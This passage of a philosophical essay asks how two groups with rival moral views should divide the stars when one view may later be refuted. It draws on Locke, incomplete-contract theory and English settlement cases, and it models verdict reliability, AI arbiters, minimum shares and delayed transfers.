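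Unlike Nora, a foundation has dealings with real people. Open Philanthropy expected to keep its implicit commitments to the groups it funded, and to cut a budget gradually over several years when it lost interest in a cause. If it became certain that chickens don't matter, it would owe nothing to the worldview that had favored them, but it might still owe two more years of funding to a charity that had counted on the money when hiring staff.

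Its trustees may also have made promises to one another. Suppose half of them care about animals and half don't, and they agreed to equal shares so that neither half could outvote the other. The shares are then a bargain between people who have each made up their minds, even though the foundation as a whole may look undecided. If an argument later convinces most of the board that chickens don't matter, a trustee who still disagrees can ask for the half promised to her side, just as Daniel can.

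## Who decides that a view has been refuted

In *Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689), Locke remarks that "every church is orthodox to itself". He imagines an Arminian and a Calvinist church in Constantinople and asks whether either may take the other's property because of their differences. He expects people to answer that the orthodox church has this right over the heretical one. Locke thinks this answer is empty, since each church considers itself orthodox and the other heretical, and no judge on earth can settle the matter.

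Locke noticed that people's patience with heresy depends on how strong they are. While they are weak, they preach toleration and put up with their neighbors' errors. Once the ruler takes their side, they lay aside "peace and charity". Asking experts doesn't help if the experts depend on the ruler. The English clergy changed their articles of faith and forms of worship to suit Henry VIII, Edward VI, Mary and Elizabeth in turn, who wanted very different things.

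A fixed division of the stars binds the welfare group even if it controls every ship. But if the agreement says that a view loses its share when reflection refutes it, the group can announce that reflection has refuted the preservation view and take the other half with a clear conscience. It may even believe the announcement. The preservation group will reply that the argument is flawed, but will have nobody to appeal to.

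### What a court could check

Ordinary contracts have the same problem. Moore and Hart (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, consider people who can't describe future events precisely enough for a court to tell afterwards which one happened. Suppose a homeowner promises a builder a bonus if the work is beautiful. The builder will say it is, the homeowner will disagree, and a judge who can't tell must ignore the term or guess. So people who expect to need a judge usually leave such terms out, or use an event a judge can check, such as the house passing an inspection. Moore and Hart add that the parties can make up for some of what is missing by including a way to revise the terms later.

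Economists call an event observable if the parties can see it, and verifiable if they can also prove it to an outsider. Rubinstein and Wolinsky credit this distinction to Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart. For example, a homeowner and a builder may both know that a house is ugly, though neither can prove it in court. Control of the ships is verifiable because anyone can count them. The refutation of a view may not even be observable, because Daniel may sincerely believe that the argument against him fails.

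These limits are less firm than they sound. Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, point out that most papers on incomplete contracts assume their restrictions on what people can write rather than derive them. If both parties can see an event, a contract can sometimes get them to report it honestly, for instance by fining both when their reports conflict. This is little help when two groups disagree about who has lost an argument, because each can honestly report that the other has.

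The groups could instead make the shares depend on an event that resembles a refutation and that outsiders can check, such as an announcement by a particular panel. But the panel might be wrong, so the groups would also have to decide how much should depend on its announcement.

### How reliable a verdict has to be

The earlier case for a conditional division assumed that reflection reliably identifies the correct view. Suppose instead that the panel's verdict is correct with probability *r*. One of the two views is correct, and it values its share of the stars at the square root of that share, as in the earlier model.

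If the favored view gets everything, the correct view ends up with all the stars when the panel is right and none when it is wrong. The expected value is therefore *r*, the chance that the panel is right. Equal shares are worth about 0.707, whichever view is correct, so giving everything to the favored view is better only if *r* is above about 71%. If value is linear in the number of stars, equal shares are worth 0.5, and *r* only has to be above 50%.

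The groups can also choose something in between. If the favored view gets a share *s*, the expected value is *r*√*s* + (1 − *r*)√(1 − *s*). This is highest when *s* = *r*² ÷ (*r*² + (1 − *r*)²), which gives an expected value of √(*r*² + (1 − *r*)²).

| Chance that the verdict is right | Value of giving everything to the favored view | Value of equal shares | Best division | Value of the best division |
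|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.707 | 50 to 50 | 0.707 |
| 60% | 0.600 | 0.707 | 69 to 31 | 0.721 |
| 70% | 0.700 | 0.707 | 84 to 16 | 0.762 |
| 80% | 0.800 | 0.707 | 94 to 6 | 0.825 |
| 90% | 0.900 | 0.707 | 98.8 to 1.2 | 0.906 |
| 99% | 0.990 | 0.707 | 99.99 to 0.01 | 0.990 |

Suppose the verdict against a view is 80% likely to be right, and the view is still left six stars in a hundred. The correct view then gets 0.97 instead of 1 if the verdict is right, and about 0.24 instead of 0 if it is wrong. The loss is four times as likely as the gain, but the gain is about eight times as large. A person who wants to do what is right, whatever it is, therefore has a reason to leave a refuted view something, even if she never promised to.

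This reason depends on the first stars mattering more than the last. If both views count every star equally, the best response to an 80% verdict is to hand over everything, and keeping six stars back lowers the expected value from 0.8 to about 0.765. The views may also differ. Suppose the welfare view counts every star equally, while the preservation view cares most about its first few strange planets. If an 80% verdict favors the welfare view, the preservation view should keep about 1.6 stars in a hundred. (All these figures treat complete success as equally valuable whichever view is correct. Somebody who thinks that much more is at stake if the welfare view is right would leave the preservation view less.)

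The probability *r* also differs from the panel's record. If the welfare view had a 20% chance of being correct before the panel met, and panels like this one are right 80% of the time, a verdict for the welfare view raises that chance only to 50%.

People also can't simply trust the verdict if the winner may have controlled the inquiry. Suppose the two views start out equally likely, and an honest inquiry would be right 90% of the time. But there is a 50% chance that the welfare group has rigged the inquiry to always find for the welfare view. The inquiry would then find for that view 95% of the time if the view is correct, and 55% of the time if it isn't. When it does, the chance that it is right is 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.55), or about 63%. That is too low to justify giving the welfare group everything, and the best division is about 75 to 25 in its favor.

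In this example, equal shares do better than handing over everything once the chance of rigging exceeds about one in three. We could still be 90% confident in a verdict *against* the welfare group, because an inquiry the group had rigged would never have reached it.

### Settlements that outlast the doubt

English courts have long enforced agreements between people who were unsure which of them was right. In *Callisher v Bischoffsheim* (1870), Callisher was about to sue the government of Honduras for money he said it owed him. Bischoffsheim promised him bonds if he would hold off for a while, but later argued that he didn't have to deliver them because Honduras had never owed anything. The court held that the promise was binding even if the claim was bad, because Callisher had given up the chance to pursue a claim he honestly believed in. If he had known that the claim was bad, making it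 would have been fraud.

*Brennan v Bolt Burdon (A Firm) and Others* (2004), a Court of Appeal case, concerned a doubt about the law. Margaret Brennan rented a flat from the London Borough of Islington and said that carbon monoxide from a faulty boiler had injured her. Her claim reached the defendants on a Saturday, just within a four-month limit, but the rules treated it as arriving on Monday, after the limit had passed. In January 2002 a judge struck out her claims against two law firms for this reason. In February a lawyer for Islington asked whether she would drop her claim against the council, and her lawyer agreed on the condition that the council didn't ask her to pay its costs.

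Less than five months later, the Court of Appeal reversed one of the decisions the judge had relied on. One of the law firms then conceded that the judge had been wrong to strike out the claim against it, but Islington insisted on its agreement with Brennan. A High Court judge released her from the agreement because both sides had misunderstood the law when they made it, but the Court of Appeal held her to it.

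Collins (2010), in *Settlement Agreements, Legal Information and the Mistake of Law Rule in Contract*, explains that the judges thought her lawyer had been in doubt, which isn't the same as making a mistake. A senior barrister had already said that the decision against her was wrong, though difficult to overturn. The court said that anyone who wants to keep their rights in case a later judgment goes their way should ask for a term to that effect. *Brennan v Bolt Burdon and Others*, a digest of the case, quotes the view that courts should reopen a settlement on such grounds only for some "truly exceptional reason".

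A more recent case, *Simantob v Shavleyan* (2019), involved two dealers in Islamic antiquities. Shavleyan owed Simantob a late-payment charge of $1,000 a day, which Shavleyan considered an unlawful penalty. In 2014 Simantob agreed to accept $800,000 instead of the full amount of over $3 million, and in return Shavleyan gave up his argument about the penalty. A judge later found that the argument had no real prospect of success. But according to Gatehouse Chambers' *Contractual promises and promises not to sue*, the Court of Appeal held that this made no difference, because the value of what Shavleyan gave up depended on the circumstances in 2014. The court distinguished people who threaten to use an argument they have no confidence in from people who know their argument is doubtful but believe in it and mean to pursue it.

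Two groups that divided the stars because they couldn't settle their moral dispute are much like litigants who settle a case. Mr Justice Marcus Smith, quoted in 11KBW's *Restitution/Compromise Agreement/Mistake*, observes that such litigants start from openly different positions, and that a settlement resolves the difference without determining who is right. The groups' agreement never assumed that the welfare group was wrong, so it wouldn't be shown to contain an error if that group later turned out to have been right. By the reasoning in *Brennan*, a group that wanted its rival's share to end if the rival's view was refuted should have asked for a term saying so.

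The requirement of good faith also applies here. Suppose the preservation group never cared about empty stars and invented its view to get a better bargain. It would be like a claimant who knows that his claim is bad, and the welfare group could fairly refuse to honor the preservation group's share. But this exception doesn't apply to Daniel, who believed in his view and still does.

### Where the comparison fails

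A court with recognized authority ended the doubt in Brennan's case, and both sides accepted that her claim had been in time. The two groups have no such court, which strengthens the case for holding the welfare group to the division. If Brennan couldn't get out of her agreement after an official ruling in her favor, the group shouldn't be able to get out of its own by announcing that it has won the argument.

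A more serious difference is which doubt the parties settled. Brennan's lawyer and the council both knew they were dealing with a point of law, but the two groups may have been thinking only about which of them would gain control. Guildhall Chambers' *The Construction of Compromise Agreements* (2005) describes a man who lost an arm in an industrial accident in Dubai. He accepted a small sum under a local statute and signed a form saying it satisfied "all claims". Lord Denning thought the man could still sue under the common law, because nobody had considered that possibility and people can't agree to give up a claim that none of them has thought of.

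Similarly, if neither group had thought about refutation, "half each" may not have settled what should happen if a view was refuted. But two groups that had argued about the stars for centuries could hardly say they hadn't thought about it, since each had been trying to refute the other.

Collins gives an economic reason for holding people to settlements: it encourages them to research the law before they sign. Brennan's lawyer could have asked whether anyone was appealing against the decision on which the judge relied. The groups couldn't make a comparable inquiry, because finding the answer might have taken another thousand years of thought, and by then one of them might have controlled every ship. They signed early because waiting was too risky, so the welfare group can't fairly be accused of carelessness.

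Litigants also usually want the money even if they are in the wrong, so a claimant who learns that her claim was bad doesn't normally wish she had lost. Ruth does have that kind of wish, and settlement law has little to offer two groups of people like her, who would both be glad to reopen the agreement. A bad division could also lose half the stars, which is far more than the money one person usually loses in a bad settlement. If any settlement qualifies as exceptional, it is probably this division, but the group asking for the exception would still have to persuade someone outside the group.

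### Choosing the judge in advance

The groups could avoid much of this trouble by agreeing on a procedure before either can guess the result. For bets about moral questions, Forethought suggests using an AI as the arbiter. The parties would agree on the date, the wording of the question, and a model, perhaps a future one, from a developer they both roughly trust. The model would have to pass agreed tests of fairness, openness and rigor. It could rule for either party or cancel the deal, though the two groups would do better to have it leave the shares unchanged instead of canceling.

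Forethought thinks an AI arbiter could be more impartial than a human one, because it would have no personal ties to the parties and its biases might be easier to examine. But it admits that the parties would have to negotiate over the model and prompt. Asking "Which use of the stars produces the most wellbeing?" almost guarantees that the welfare group wins, while asking "Does anyone have a duty to fill an empty star?" gives the preservation group a much better chance. The two sides can agree on fair wording more easily before either knows which wording would help it.

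AI advisers could also disagree. Forethought expects that people may consult superintelligent advisers with different training and personalities, which could lead people who started out very similar to quite different conclusions. If one adviser tells the groups to fill the stars and another tells them to leave the stars alone, an agreement that depends on "what a superintelligent AI concludes" would not settle the dispute, and the winner could quote whichever adviser it likes.

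The groups could benefit from this disagreement by changing the shares only when two advisers agree. Suppose each adviser is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. They agree 68% of the time, and when they do, they are right about 94% of the time. If the view they favor gets everything when they agree, and the shares stay equal when they don't, the expected value in the square-root model is about 0.866, compared with 0.825 for the best use of a single adviser.

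However, two advisers that learned from the same books may make the same mistakes, and then the second adds almost nothing. Letting each group choose one adviser would make the advisers more different, but each group might choose one that always took its side. The advisers would then never agree, and each group would keep its half. The groups would miss whatever reflection could have taught them, but this would at least protect the weaker group.

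Forethought would also let parties give a future model they agree on the power to void a foolish deal. A winner that regretted the result and wanted an excuse would call the deal a mistake, so the parties would need to choose this model just as carefully.

### Asking the people who would lose

The agreement could instead end a view's share only when the view's own holders accept the refutation. Locke says that "faith is not faith without believing", and that arguments can change what people really think but imprisonment or the loss of property can't. This clause gives the welfare group a reason to argue well, and it makes the group's announcements irrelevant. Acceptance is also easy to verify, since anyone can count votes.

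But people can be made to say they have changed their minds, as Locke's example of the English clergy shows. If the clause counted only declarations, the welfare group could threaten the preservation group's home planets until its members all said they had converted. The Mormon Church's revelation of 1890 would have met such a test. A better clause would require a secret ballot, run by outsiders, with no reward or punishment for the result. It might also require a second ballot a generation later, so that a sudden panic couldn't decide the matter.

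Although the clause would rarely take stars from a correct view, it would often leave them with a mistaken one. Daniel could refuse to hear the argument, or he could accept it and still vote to keep his stars.

It adds less than it seems to, because converts could release the welfare group from its promise anyway. It mainly gives them an orderly way to do so, which may be all that people like Ruth need.

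### A minimum share

A guaranteed minimum share limits the damage from a mistaken verdict. The best minimum depends on how reliable the verdict is, which the groups may not know when they sign. In the square-root model, a 10% minimum does better than no minimum if the verdict is less than about 86% likely to be right. At 80%, it gives an expected value of about 0.822, almost as good as the ideal division. It does the most harm when the verdict is certain to be right, lowering the expected value from 1 to about 0.949. With a 1% minimum, that loss falls to about 0.005, and the minimum helps if the verdict is less than about 95% likely to be right.

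A minimum also helps people like Daniel. If the loser keeps a tenth, a conditional division at even odds is worth about 0.632 to him, compared with 0.5 without a minimum and 0.707 for a guaranteed half. He therefore gets almost two-thirds of the benefit of full insurance. A preservation group that included people like Ruth and people like Daniel might well accept this, since the verdict would still decide who gets most of the stars.

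The groups would also have less reason to corrupt the panel. Without a minimum, if the panel rules for the welfare group, that group gains 50 units and the preservation group loses everything it has. With a 10% minimum, 40 units change hands. That is still a strong reason to cheat, but the loser no longer risks losing everything it cares about, a prospect that might drive it to start a war instead.

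The minimum should probably be particular systems that each group names in advance, so that the losing group keeps the ones it values most. Cruel uses of those systems would still be prohibited.

### Waiting before the stars change hands

Locke says he would become a merchant if his prince ordered it, because the prince could set him up again if the business failed. He won't let the prince choose his religion, because nobody could make up for the loss of heaven. The groups should be similarly cautious about mistakes they can't repair. If they wrongly leave a star empty, they can settle it later, but nobody can return a planet to its untouched state after cities have been built on it.

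That is a good reason to wait between the verdict and the transfer. In Brennan's case, the law that had persuaded her lawyer to settle lasted less than five months after the settlement. Errors in moral reasoning could take much longer to find, but even a long wait may waste little of a star's life. A star like the Sun shines for about ten billion years, so leaving it unused for another thousand wastes about a ten-millionth of that time.

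A second panel might use the delay to look for errors, without knowing how each member of the first had voted. The groups could also transfer the disputed stars in stages, say a tenth each century, and stop if a later panel disagreed. If a mistake came to light after two centuries, the holders of the correct view would have lost only a fifth of those stars.

Delay is also risky, because a group that expects to lose its stars in a thousand years can use that time to build warships and has a strong reason to keep asking for more reviews. To prevent this, the groups could limit the number of reviews and keep inspecting each other's fleets until the last transfer. They could also put the disputed stars under a third party's control. But if one group already controls every ship, it can skip the delay as easily as it can break any other term. The delay clause would at least make the violation obvious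 to everyone, including the group's own members.

The delay protects the two views unequally. If the panel rejects the preservation view, the preservation group's stars are still empty and the welfare group can settle them. If the panel rejects the welfare view, billions of people may already live around the welfare group's stars, and nobody could decently remove them to empty the planets again. A conditional division can treat the views equally only for stars that neither group has used, so groups that want the verdict to matter should leave most of the stars alone until the panel decides.
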